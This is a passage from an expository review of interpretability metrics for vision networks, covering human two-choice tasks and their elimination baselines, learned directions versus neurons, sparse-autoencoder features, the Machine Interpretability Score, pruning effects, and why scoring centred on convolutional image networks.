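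Zimmermann and colleagues also made the task harder for two of the networks by taking the new photographs from less extreme points in the ranking while keeping the same reference images. Even when the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, performance dropped sharply with natural reference images and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. Units that scored high on the easy task didn't reliably score high on the harder ones.

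The harder task could be unfair if a unit responds to one thing at its highest activations and to another at slightly lower ones. Zimmermann and colleagues examined fifteen GoogLeNet units and found that each unit's activations formed a single peak with smooth tails and no separate cluster at the top. This makes such a mixed response less plausible but doesn't rule it out, because a unit that responds most strongly to cats and slightly less to cars could also produce a smooth distribution. Even then, the drop would show that the top images are a poor guide to the unit's overall behaviour. Network Dissection's tight threshold and CLIP-Dissect's labels have the same problem.

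Human testing is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data partly to help others develop automated measures, and Zimmermann later worked on one that replaces the participants with an image-similarity model.

### Answers by elimination

A participant can solve a two-choice trial without understanding the unit. Suppose a unit detects fish scales, the nine weakly activating images all show dogs, and so does one of the new photographs. The participant can rule out the dog and pick the other photograph without noticing the scales. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants said they had used this strategy. The condition without reference images could not measure how much this strategy helped, because it removed the weakly activating images too.

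In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for two of the networks Zimmermann and colleagues studied, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating reference images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking, around position 25,000 of 50,000. The middle-ranked images show little or nothing about what the unit detects, so participants who relied on them should have scored about 50%.

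Participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (2,480 trials, 95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials, 95% confidence interval 51.3% to 55.9%). The true baseline is therefore above 50% and differs between networks. ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the original study, but the ranking reverses when Colin and colleagues compare each network's score with that network's baseline.

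| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in percentage points | 23 | 26 |
| Difference as a share of the possible improvement | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The last row, which is not from the paper, shows that the reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. Suppose that participants understand some of the units and use elimination for the rest. On ResNet-50, elimination alone gives 60%, so understanding can add up to 40 points. Participants gained 23 of these, or 57.5%. The same calculation for ViT-B/32 gives 26.4 / 46.4 = 56.9%, which is nearly the same.

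The control experiment shows that a three-point gap between raw scores means very little when the baselines differ by six points, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable network. Colin and colleagues measured baselines for only two of the nine networks, so it is unclear how all nine would compare after correcting for baselines. A large benefit of scale seems unlikely, but the ranking of the networks is not reliable.

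### Neurons compared with learned directions

The two-choice results also depend on the basis. Zimmermann and colleagues tested individual units and acknowledged that doing so assumes features line up with units. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and VGG-16 in three experiments with 481 participants.

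They chose 80 neurons in each network and found a related direction for each one. They took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and recorded the activations of its whole layer on these images in a table, A. They then approximated the table as

A ≈ Z Dᵀ

where D contains ten directions, Z records how strongly each direction is present in each image, and neither contains negative numbers. This technique is called non-negative matrix factorization. Like a sparse autoencoder, it produces a dictionary of directions, but here the dictionary has only ten entries and is specific to one neuron's images. Colin and colleagues kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images and ran the two-choice task on it as if it were a neuron.

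In the first experiment, on ResNet-50, participants scored 83.5% for the learned directions and 78.8% for the neurons. For the remaining two experiments, Colin and colleagues tried to make elimination harder by choosing weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones. For a unit that detects fish scales, for instance, both sets would contain fish.

| | Neurons | Learned directions |
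|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The learned directions did better than neurons in both networks, and their advantage grew in deeper layers. On ResNet-50, the advantage also grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points when elimination became harder, which suggests that elimination doesn't explain it. Colin and colleagues also found that the directions influenced the network's output at least as much as the neurons did, so the directions are relevant to the network as well as easy to recognize.

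The neurons of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were about equally interpretable, but ResNet-50's learned directions scored significantly higher than VGG-16's, a difference that testing only neurons would have missed.

Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet-50. They measured how closely each learned direction lined up with a single neuron, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over all neurons) to 1 (a single neuron). The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16. In a layer of 256 neurons, these values would correspond to directions spread evenly over about 100 and 86 neurons. The difference is statistically clear but small. It also doesn't establish superposition, because rotating the layer would also spread directions over many neurons.

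The ranking of the two networks is less certain than the advantage of learned directions over neurons. The 3.6-point gap is smaller than the baseline difference the 2026 study found between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues inspected the trials and judged that matching the categories only partly prevented elimination, so the baselines of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 may still differ.

Other evidence suggests that neurons are not the best basis. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, explanations based on principal components (the directions along which a layer's activations vary most) were more interpretable than those based on neurons. This is compatible with Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment, because neurons can be much more interpretable than random directions and still less interpretable than directions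 found by an algorithm.

### Clicking and describing

In the 2026 study, Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two tasks that participants can't answer by ruling out a wrong image. In one, participants click where they think a feature is active in a new image. In the other, they describe the feature in a short sentence.

Both tasks use features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Colin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the last layer of each network, with a dictionary of 3,840 or 7,680 features. To compare similar features across networks, they used the same 559 ImageNet photographs, each from a different broad category, for every network. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's outputs and selected the three features that mattered most to its prediction for each photograph. The same feature could be selected for more than one photograph, so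 each network had between 545 and 1,305 different features.

Participants see a synthetic image for the feature, nine natural images that activate it strongly, and a heatmap for each natural image showing where the feature is active. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes.

The clicking task gives a localizability score. Let p be the share of pixels in the new image's heatmap whose values are no higher than the value at the clicked point. Let m be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

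s = 0.5 × p / m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

Suppose the feature is active in a small part of the image, so 70% of the pixels are at or below the mean, and the participant clicks on a pixel at the 91st percentile. Then s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.91 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.85. A click on the most active pixel scores 1, and a click on a pixel with the mean value scores 0.5.

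Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance level for every feature, which is meant to make scores comparable across networks. But the expected score for completely random clicks is 0.75 − 0.5m, or 0.40 in the example, so the chance level still depends on the shape of the heatmap. People also don't click at random. They may tend to click on the main object in a photograph, which is often where features that matter for classification are active. Colin and colleagues don't report running the clicking task with uninformative explanations, the control that exposed the problem with the two-choice task.

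The written descriptions get two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility measures how well a description fits the feature's nine most activating images. CLIP compares the text with a small crop around the most active point in each image, and unrelated image-text pairs score 0.19 on average. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, using a language model that converts sentences into lists of numbers. Participants also rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

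### Scores of six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues tested two supervised networks, which were trained on labelled images, and four foundation models, which are general-purpose networks that can be adapted to many tasks. Of the foundation models, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. Five of the six networks are in the same size class, and the sixth, ViT-S, is smaller. The analysis includes about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

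| | Type | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

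All four foundation models scored significantly lower than ViT-B, the supervised network of comparable size, on both the clicking task and the descriptions. Participants' confidence predicted these scores poorly. They felt most confident about DINOv2, which scored lowest on localizability and agreement.

The gap between ViT-B and the foundation models persisted in several checks. Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with heatmaps from a different method, and ViT-B still came first. When they rescored the descriptions with six other image-text models, ViT-B remained the best of the five larger networks and SigLIP the worst, even when SigLIP was used for the scoring. A second autoencoder trained from different random starting values recovered only about half of the features in CLIP and DINOv3, but leaving out the features that did not reappear changed each network's localizability by at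 most 3.3 points.

The evidence for an advantage of supervised networks in general is weaker. ViT-S scored less than a point above CLIP and DINOv3 on localizability, and it scored below both with the other heatmaps. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also differed by almost nine points, which is more than the gap between ViT-B and the best foundation model. The choice of features may also have helped the supervised networks, because Colin and colleagues selected features that were important for sorting images into labelled categories, which these networks were trained to do.

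None of the three interpretability measures correlated significantly with performance at classifying images, dividing them into labelled regions, or grouping the parts of an object. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is largely independent of capability and that the foundation models' low scores do not reflect a trade-off with performance.

Six networks are too few to support this conclusion. With six data points, a correlation must be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlations with classification and region labelling ranged from −0.48 to −0.77, and those with grouping were close to zero. These results are compatible with no relationship, but also with a fairly strong tendency for more capable networks to be less interpretable. They make it unlikely that interpretability rises steeply with capability, which fits what Zimmermann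 and colleagues found with a different task and mostly different networks.

The positive findings need the same caution. Localizability was higher in networks whose representations better matched people's judgements about which broad kinds of things are similar, but the correlation was significant on only one of two datasets (0.84, against 0.71 on the other). Localizability was more closely related to how concentrated a feature's activity was within the image. Colin and colleagues tested more than thirty correlations on the same six networks, so a few would probably have looked significant by chance.

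The study tested more than a thousand features in each of ViT-B and DINOv2, enough to show that people understood the selected features of ViT-B better. It can't identify the cause, because the networks differ in training data, training objective and patch size, and six networks are too few to separate these influences. To find the cause, researchers would need to train networks that differ in only one of these respects and run the same tasks on each.

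## Replacing human judges with image similarity

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants in the two-choice task with a program that compares images. They call the resulting score the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). Scoring every unit in a network averages less than an hour on one graphics processor, so they could cover more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Testing that many units with people would have cost over a billion dollars.

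The program uses DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look. DreamSim combines several vision networks, and its developers fine-tuned it on people's judgements of similarity.

### Calculating the Machine Interpretability Score

Each trial has the same parts as in the human task: nine strongly activating reference images (E⁺), nine weakly activating ones (E⁻), and one new image of each kind (q⁺ and q⁻). The program has to decide which new image is which.

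It first computes how similar a new image q is to a set of reference images E. This is the average of DreamSim's ratings f:

s(q, E) = mean of f(q, e) over the nine images e in E

Each rating is a cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. The program then computes how much better each new image fits the strongly activating set than the weakly activating one:

Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

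The subtraction helps because some photographs look moderately similar to almost everything. A cluttered street scene might get fairly high ratings for both sets, which cancel out.

If Δ⁺ is larger than Δ⁻, the program prefers the correct answer. A sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the gap between them into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = σ((Δ⁺ − Δ⁻) / 0.16)

The MIS is the average of p over 20 trials with different images. Suppose one trial for a unit that detects fish scales gives these similarities:

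| | To strongly activating images | To weakly activating images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating new image | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Weakly activating new image | 0.24 | 0.34 | −0.10 |

The gap is 0.20 − (−0.10) = 0.30. Dividing it by 0.16 gives 1.875, and σ(1.875) = 0.87. If ten of the unit's trials gave this result and the other ten gave 0.50 because their images contained no useful clue, the unit's MIS would be about 0.68.

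The published paper and an earlier preprint, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, both give a formula that multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing, which is almost certainly a misprint. The gap between Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ can't exceed 4, so multiplying would limit the score to σ(0.64) = 0.65, but the reported averages for whole networks are between about 0.80 and 0.91. In the example, multiplying would give 0.51. The printed formula could be right only if the similarities were on a much larger scale than the paper describes.

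The constant 0.16 is the only number that Zimmermann and colleagues fitted to human data. They chose it using a random 5% of the units that people had already tested, so that the machine scores would cover roughly the same range as the human ones.

The images come from ImageNet's training set of about 1.3 million photographs. For each unit, the 180 photographs that activate it most serve as reference images across the 20 trials, and the next 20 serve as new images. The weakly activating images are selected in the same way from the other end of the ranking. The standard score for a unit therefore depends on 200 photographs from each end of the ranking, each group less than 0.02% of the training set.

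The formula also rewards answers by elimination, the weakness of the human task. Rearranging the terms makes this visible:

Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ = s(q⁺, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺)

The strongly and weakly activating images count equally. Suppose a unit's strongly activating images have nothing in common, so both new images have a similarity of 0.25 to them. The weakly activating reference images all show dogs. The weakly activating new image also shows a dog and has a similarity of 0.55 to them, while the strongly activating new image has a similarity of 0.25. The gap is 0.25 + 0.55 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.30, the same as for the fish-scale unit, so p is again 0.87, although nobody could say what activates this unit.

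### Agreement with human scores

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the MIS with the human scores from 2023. They also recalculated it with two older similarity models, DISTS and LPIPS.

| Similarity model | Correlation across networks | Correlation across units |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.98 | about 0.5 |

The correlation across units is the better evidence. Each human score is based on only about 30 responses, so it contains some random variation. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated this variation and estimated that even a perfect measure would reach a correlation of only about 0.82. The MIS comes close to this noise ceiling when it uses DreamSim, so it would be hard to tell from the existing human data whether a future measure is better.

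LPIPS reaches the same correlation across networks while predicting individual units much less well, so the correlation is less impressive than it looks. The comparison has 14 data points from only nine networks, because people had tested two of the networks in several settings. All nine networks scored around 80% on the standard task, so the lower scores in the comparison probably come from harder versions of it. Any reasonable similarity model would also score lower on those versions.

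The most convincing test used units that nobody had tested before. Zimmermann and colleagues computed the MIS of all such units in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, then selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network. The high group averaged 0.99 in both networks, while the low group averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They then had 236 people recruited online do the two-choice task for these units.

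People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, with randomly chosen units from the earlier study in between. The human averages were also close to the predicted values. Across the newly tested units, the correlation between human and machine scores was 0.85. A correlation this high is easier to get with units from the two extremes than with a random sample, but the experiment shows that the MIS can identify units people will find easy or hard to interpret before anyone is tested.

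The score also works when synthetic images replace the natural reference images. The correlation across networks was 0.95 without any change to the constant. A unit can have different scores for natural and synthetic images, so the MIS depends on both the unit and the method used to explain it.

These results make the MIS a good substitute for the two-choice task, at least for image networks like those tested. But because the MIS reproduces human answers, it also reproduces people's success by elimination, which differed between networks. Researchers could repeat Colin and colleagues' control with uninformative images for all 835 networks with little effort.

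### A survey of 835 networks

Almost all the networks came from timm, a public library of image models. Zimmermann and colleagues left out each network's first and last layers, as well as units whose activation stayed constant across the training set. Most networks had few constant units, but in 22 networks they made up more than 5% of the total.

Network averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet, from 2014, scored highest. This narrow range helps explain why Zimmermann and colleagues found so few significant differences in their human study of nine networks. They had designed that study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, which is nearly the whole range of the larger survey.

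Most of the variation between networks comes from their worst units. The best units score about 0.95 in almost every network, while the score at the 5th percentile varies much more. In networks with an unusually wide spread, the scores form two clusters. One resembles the distribution in an ordinary network, and the other lies just above 0.5, where the images give almost no information about the unit. A network's average therefore depends largely on the share of its units in the second cluster.

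The four networks with the widest spread were three versions of ResMLP and GMixer-24. These networks cut an image into patches and process them with fully connected layers instead of convolution or attention. Zimmermann and colleagues show four hard-to-interpret units from these networks, three of which are in layers that combine information from different patches. Such units may be hard to interpret in themselves, or they may be poorly summarized by averaging their outputs into one number per image, a method that suits convolutional channels.

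More accurate networks tended to have lower scores. The correlation between average MIS and ImageNet accuracy was between −0.5 and −0.6, so accuracy accounts for at most about a third of the variation in average MIS. Input resolution made no apparent difference.

Higher accuracy doesn't always come with a lower MIS. One version of ResNet-50 is 12 points more accurate than GoogLeNet (81.2% versus 69.2%), yet its average MIS is almost the same (0.901 versus 0.908). The decline in MIS is clearer among the most accurate networks, such as a CAFormer with 88.1% accuracy and a score of 0.864. The networks also differ in architecture and training data, and the survey can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of accuracy. Its results may not apply to foundation models, because all 835 networks were trained at least partly on ImageNet's labels.

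Zimmermann and colleagues also ran the survey on a harder version of the task, with new images from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of each unit's activations. The network averages fell below about 0.8, consistent with the drop in the human experiments.

### Depth, width and layer type

Scores also vary with a layer's position. On average, they start high, fall over the first fifth of the network, rise steadily and fall again in the last tenth. Layers that are wide compared with others in the same network score higher, possibly because they have less superposition.

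Zimmermann and colleagues report strong correlations for both effects, but they calculated these from the averages of 30 groups for depth and five for width. The correlations across individual layers are much weaker.

| | Across group averages | Across individual layers |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, convolutional and fully connected layers | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Depth, batch normalization layers | 0.77 | 0.33 |
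| Width, convolutional and fully connected layers | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Width, batch normalization layers | 0.41 | 0.06 |

Averaging removes most of the differences between layers of similar width, so the trend is real, but width is a poor predictor of any particular layer's interpretability. A correlation of 0.26 means that width accounts for about 7% of the variation. Zimmermann and colleagues see the result as a hint that widening layers could make a network more interpretable, though they note that wide layers may differ from narrow ones in other ways, such as depth. Testing this would require training the same network at several widths.

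In the survey, fully connected (linear) layers scored slightly higher than convolutional layers. Both mostly scored higher than normalization layers, which rescale the outputs of other layers. Batch normalization scored higher than layer normalization, the type common in transformers.

These differences are small but statistically significant. However, many networks contain only some of these layer types, so the comparison partly reflects differences between architectures. In vision transformers, the analysis covered only the fully connected layers in the attention heads, which process every patch separately. The result still shows that a unit can score well on the MIS without being convolutional. Its implications for fully connected networks in general depend on how these layers receive the image, which a later section discusses.

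### Other scores based on similar images

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, had already proposed a simpler score, the Interpretability Index. It measures how similar a unit's five most activating images, x₁ to x₅, are to one another:

II = (1/5) × Σⱼ Σₖ sim(xⱼ, xₖ)

Both sums run from 1 to 5 and include each image's comparison with itself. The index has no natural scale, so a unit's value is meaningful only when compared with the values of other units scored the same way.

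Suppose three of the five images show cars and two show cats. Of the ten pairs, only four match (three pairs of cars and one of cats), so the index is low. If all five showed cars, all ten pairs would match. But a polysemantic unit can still have a high index if its five strongest activations all happen to come from images of cars.

Unlike the MIS, the index ignores weakly activating images, so a unit can't score well through elimination. But the score also doesn't fall when hundreds of similar images fail to activate the unit, so a unit that responds to five particular photographs of red cars could score as well as one that responds to red cars in general.

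The evidence that the index agrees with human judgement is weaker than for the MIS. Klindt and colleagues tested the similarity model, LPIPS, rather than the index itself. They used LPIPS to choose between the two images in trials from the 2023 human study and checked whether its choices agreed with people's. The agreement was moderate for two early layers of a ResNet-50, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and worse for later layers. They therefore limited the rest of their network analysis to an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

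They looked for directions in that layer that score higher than its neurons. Their best method was K-means, which groups images with similar activations across the whole layer and uses the centre of each group as a direction. With 256 groups, the directions scored higher than the layer's 256 neurons and the directions from several other methods, including a sparse autoencoder.

Even adding two neurons together sometimes helped. For neurons a and b, Klindt and colleagues define synergy as

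II(a + b) − max(II(a), II(b))

after putting both neurons' activations on the same scale. Most pairs had negative synergy, like the earlier example of adding a wheel neuron to a fur neuron. But a considerable number of pairs had positive synergy. This can happen if, for instance, one neuron responds to cats and cars and another to cats and ships, because their sum is highest for cats. Neurons that already scored well gained the least from being combined.

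The method needs only images and recorded activations, not a convolutional network, so Klindt and colleagues could also apply it to brains. They used recordings from 449 sites in the visual cortex of macaques viewing 1,379 images. They scored the recordings with a program that performs the two-choice task, and directions found by K-means again did better than individual sites.

The MIS results for learned directions are more mixed. In one GoogLeNet layer, the original units averaged 0.912, and features from sparse autoencoders scored about the same. In a ResNet-50 layer, the original units averaged 0.854. Zimmermann and colleagues trained autoencoders on that layer with ten times as many features as units, and the features averaged up to 0.922. Autoencoders that used fewer features at a time mostly scored higher. An autoencoder may therefore help most in layers whose own units score poorly.

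Neither score reveals why a unit does badly. Its images might fall into two clear groups, such as cats and cars, or have nothing in common at all. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes separate measures for these cases. It converts each unit's example images into representations of their meaning and calculates four quantities:

- Clarity is how easily a person can see a common theme in the examples.
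- Polysemanticity is the degree to which the examples contain several distinct themes.
- Similarity is how close the themes of two units are.
- Redundancy is how much a set of units repeats the same themes.

Redundancy matters for network scores, because a layer with fifty nearly identical wheel detectors would have an excellent average MIS. The paper's user studies compare clarity, polysemanticity and similarity with human perception.

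### High scores in untrained and damaged networks

Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and computed its MIS after each one. The score was above chance before training began. Many of the untrained units responded mainly to colour, and photographs with similar colours get high similarity scores from DreamSim and also look alike to people.

Klindt and colleagues found the same problem when they compared neurons with directions found by K-means. The directions scored higher than the neurons in untrained networks as well as trained ones, probably because even random filters give similar activations to similar-looking images, so grouping images by their activations also groups them by appearance. The directions' higher scores are therefore not enough to show that training created the features they represent.

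During the first epoch of Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, the average MIS rose to about 0.93, mostly because of the later layers. It then declined over the rest of training while accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors that people easily recognize, and that further training replaces these with more complex ones. A simple detector might respond to the colour blue, which makes it slightly more likely that an image shows a fish. The units whose scores fell most fit this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis based on one training run.

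A network that no longer works can also score highly. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned GoogLeNet by removing varying shares of its weights, then measured the MIS with and without retraining. Some of the networks that weren't retrained had high scores even though their accuracy was about 0.1%, the same as guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Across all the networks, the correlation between the share of weights removed and the MIS was only 0.092.

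Von Rad and Seuffert point out that this doesn't contradict the definition of the score. A network that mainly distinguishes colours could be useless for classification, while a person could still predict which of its units an image will activate. The damaged networks had also kept some of their trained weights, so they may still have had useful detectors whose outputs later layers could no longer combine correctly. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier study that used a different score, found that pruning did not reduce ResNet-50's interpretability until it removed so many weights that accuracy fell. In both studies, moderate pruning made little difference to interpretability, but the MIS can stay high even after accuracy has collapsed.

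Von Rad and Seuffert also found that the units in GoogLeNet's output layer consistently had low MIS, which is harder to reconcile with the idea behind the score. Each of these units stands for one class, so its strongly activating images should mostly show that class and be easy to match. The units for classes that a network recognized well did not have higher scores either. In three pruned networks, all correlations between a class's accuracy and its unit's MIS were below 0.09.

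One possible explanation is that photographs of the same class can look quite different. A person who knows what a musical instrument is can match two unlike examples, but a program that compares appearance may fail to. If so, the MIS would underestimate the interpretability of units that respond to abstract categories. The survey left out every network's last layer, so it provides no evidence either way. Running the human task on these output units would show whether people find them as difficult as the MIS suggests.

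These weaknesses matter more if researchers use the score as a training target. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an automated measure could be used to optimize networks for interpretability, and the MIS paper calls for a version suited to this purpose. It also warns that the resulting networks could have excellent scores while their decisions remain obscure. In the training experiment, the ResNet-50 averaged 0.93 after a single epoch, higher than any of the 835 fully trained networks, so a network could raise its score by keeping its simple colour and shape detectors and never learning the more complex ones.

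## Why the scores were built for convolutional image networks

All the scores described so far were first built for image networks, and most for convolutional ones. Plausible reasons are that researchers can lay a channel's activation map over a labelled photograph, large sets of such photographs already existed, people can judge a photograph at a glance, and researchers could build on shared networks and a long tradition in visual neuroscience.

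If the missing activation map were the only obstacle, scoring a fully connected network would require little more than a different formula. But a lack of labels or readable inputs would make even a convolutional network hard to score when its input is a sensor recording instead of a photograph.

### Evidence for the concentration

No one appears to have published a count of interpretability scores by network architecture. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, has the nearest figures. In 75% of the papers it covers, the model being explained is a neural network, and the most common inputs are images, text and tables. Most papers (64%) explain single predictions, while 30% explain some property of the model as a whole. These figures don't show how many of the networks were convolutional.

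The evidence that the field concentrated on convolutional image networks is therefore narrower. Zhang and colleagues write in their survey that methods for finding the meaning of hidden units mainly focus on computer vision. Of the ten such works on trained networks in their overview, nine deal with images and one with language. The other evidence is the scope of the best-known methods.

Before deep learning, researchers tried to turn networks into if-then rules. Zhang and colleagues report that many of these methods were designed for fully connected networks. Researchers usually tested them on small tables, such as the Iris dataset of flower measurements. The columns of a table already have names, so people can understand a rule such as "if income is low and late payments are high, refuse the loan" as written.

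Rule extraction works badly for networks with many inputs. With n yes-or-no inputs, a rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, which gives 3ⁿ possible combinations. For 20 inputs that is about 3.5 billion. One of the earliest methods, the KT algorithm, uses the sign of each weight to reduce the number to 2ⁿ, or about a million. For a small image of 784 pixels, both counts are unmanageably large, and a rule about individual pixels would mean little to a reader. Fully connected networks did attract interpretability research when small tables were the usual test data. Scoring hidden units became attractive for images, where the inputs have no useful names.

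### The layers that Network Dissection left out

Bau and colleagues describe Network Dissection as a method for any convolutional layer, and they scored only convolutional layers. But some of their networks also had large fully connected layers. AlexNet has 1,376 channels across its five convolutional layers and 4,096 units in each of its two hidden fully connected layers, so scoring every convolutional channel would cover only 14% of its hidden units.

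Two of the experiments involve the fully connected layers, but only by changing them. In one, Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet without dropout, which normally switches off random units in the fully connected layers during training. The last convolutional layer then had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. The fully connected layers evidently influence what the channels learn, but the experiment doesn't show what the units in those layers respond to.

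The other is the experiment on width, in which Bau and colleagues removed the fully connected layers and tripled the number of channels in the last convolutional layer. They averaged each of that layer's activation maps to one number and connected these numbers directly to the class outputs. This connection is itself fully connected, but it adds no hidden units. They don't explain why they removed the original fully connected layers, but size may have been one reason. The first of those layers receives every position of every channel, so tripling the channels would have increased its weights from about 38 million to 113 million.

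Removing the hidden fully connected layers also makes the result harder to interpret. Bau and colleagues compared the widened network with the standard AlexNet, so the additional detectors could come from the greater width, the missing layers or both. Without hidden layers after them, the channels contribute directly to the class scores, which may make them more likely to respond to recognizable things. A fair test of width would also need a version with 256 channels and no hidden fully connected layers.

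*Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018) gives the usual reason for excluding other layers, which is that Network Dissection applies only to convolutional layers because they maintain spatial information. Later studies made similar choices even when their methods didn't require a spatial map. In their human study of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues sampled convolutional layers, normalization layers and the outputs of blocks with skip connections. For the vision transformers, they used only fully connected layers that process each position separately.

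### The IoU without an activation map

For each photograph, a fully connected unit outputs a single number, while a convolutional channel with a 14 by 14 activation map outputs 196. The channel's mask can be compared with a concept's label at every pixel, which gives 50,176 comparisons for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. That count overstates the evidence, because the mask is based on only 196 values, and neighbouring values depend on overlapping parts of the photograph.

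Suppose a researcher applied Network Dissection's rules to a fully connected unit without changing them. The threshold would select the top 0.5% of photographs instead of the top 0.5% of positions. The mask for each photograph would cover either all of it or none of it, and the IoU sum would become

IoU = A / (B + C)

where A is the number of concept pixels in the selected photographs, B is the number of all pixels in the selected photographs, and C is the number of concept pixels in the other photographs.

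Suppose a probe set has 10,000 photographs, 50 of which contain wheels, and a unit detects wheels perfectly, so its threshold selects exactly those 50. If wheels cover 3% of each, A is 1.5 photographs' worth of pixels, B is 50 and C is zero. The IoU is 1.5 / 50 = 0.03, so the unit fails the 0.04 cut-off. A perfect kitchen detector scores 1, because scene labels cover the whole photograph. For perfect detectors, the formula now measures only how much of the photograph the concept fills.

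Counting photographs instead of pixels fixes this problem. The wheel detector is then active on exactly the 50 photographs that show wheels, so its IoU is 1. This requires only a list of the concepts in each photograph, which takes much less work to produce than outlines. It also uses less evidence, since a 14 by 14 map would provide 9,800 selected positions instead of 50 selected photographs. A larger probe set can make up for this.

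The loss of location is harder to make up for when two concepts usually appear together. Suppose 45 of the 50 photographs with wheels also show a road, and five other photographs show a road without wheels. The wheel detector's IoU for "road" is 45 / 55 = 0.82, high enough to look like a good match. An activation map would show that the detector responds to wheels rather than road, since the active region would cover the wheels and hardly any of the road.

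Zimmermann and colleagues describe the same problem for people. The photographs that most activate a feather detector will probably show birds, so a viewer can't easily tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky. The researcher needs photographs that show feathers without birds, or birds with their feathers hidden, rather than more of the same kind.

Hiding parts of the input can also produce a map for a fully connected unit. RISE, the method behind the heatmaps in the 2026 study by Colin and colleagues, works this way. It needs only the image and the unit's resulting value, so it could be used for any unit in a network that receives images. The map shows which parts of the image affect the unit, which is not quite the same as where a channel is active, and making it takes many runs of the network per photograph. A unit without an activation map can therefore still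 be scored, but less conveniently and with more computation.

### Labelled photographs

Network Dissection also needed pixel labels, which Bau and colleagues could take from existing collections instead of paying for new ones. *CoSy* and other later papers describe the need for these labels as the method's main constraint.

Medical images are a rough test of how much the labels matter, because the networks are convolutional but the labels vary. *Demystifying Brain Tumour Segmentation Networks* (2019) applies Network Dissection to networks that outline tumours in brain scans. Training such a network requires outlined tumour regions, so suitable labels already existed. The paper reports filters that detect individual concepts, which might include the swollen tissue around a tumour or the dead tissue inside it. This shows that the method can be used outside everyday photographs when the labels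 exist, though it isn't surprising to find filters for concepts the network was trained to outline.

*An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (2022) reports that such labels are generally not available for mammograms. Its system builds on Network Dissection but has people decide what each unit detects, instead of matching units to labels automatically. It records each unit's highest activation on every image and shows people the images with the highest values. Without labels to compare the activation maps with, the researchers reduced each map to a single number, so the same procedure would work for a fully connected unit.

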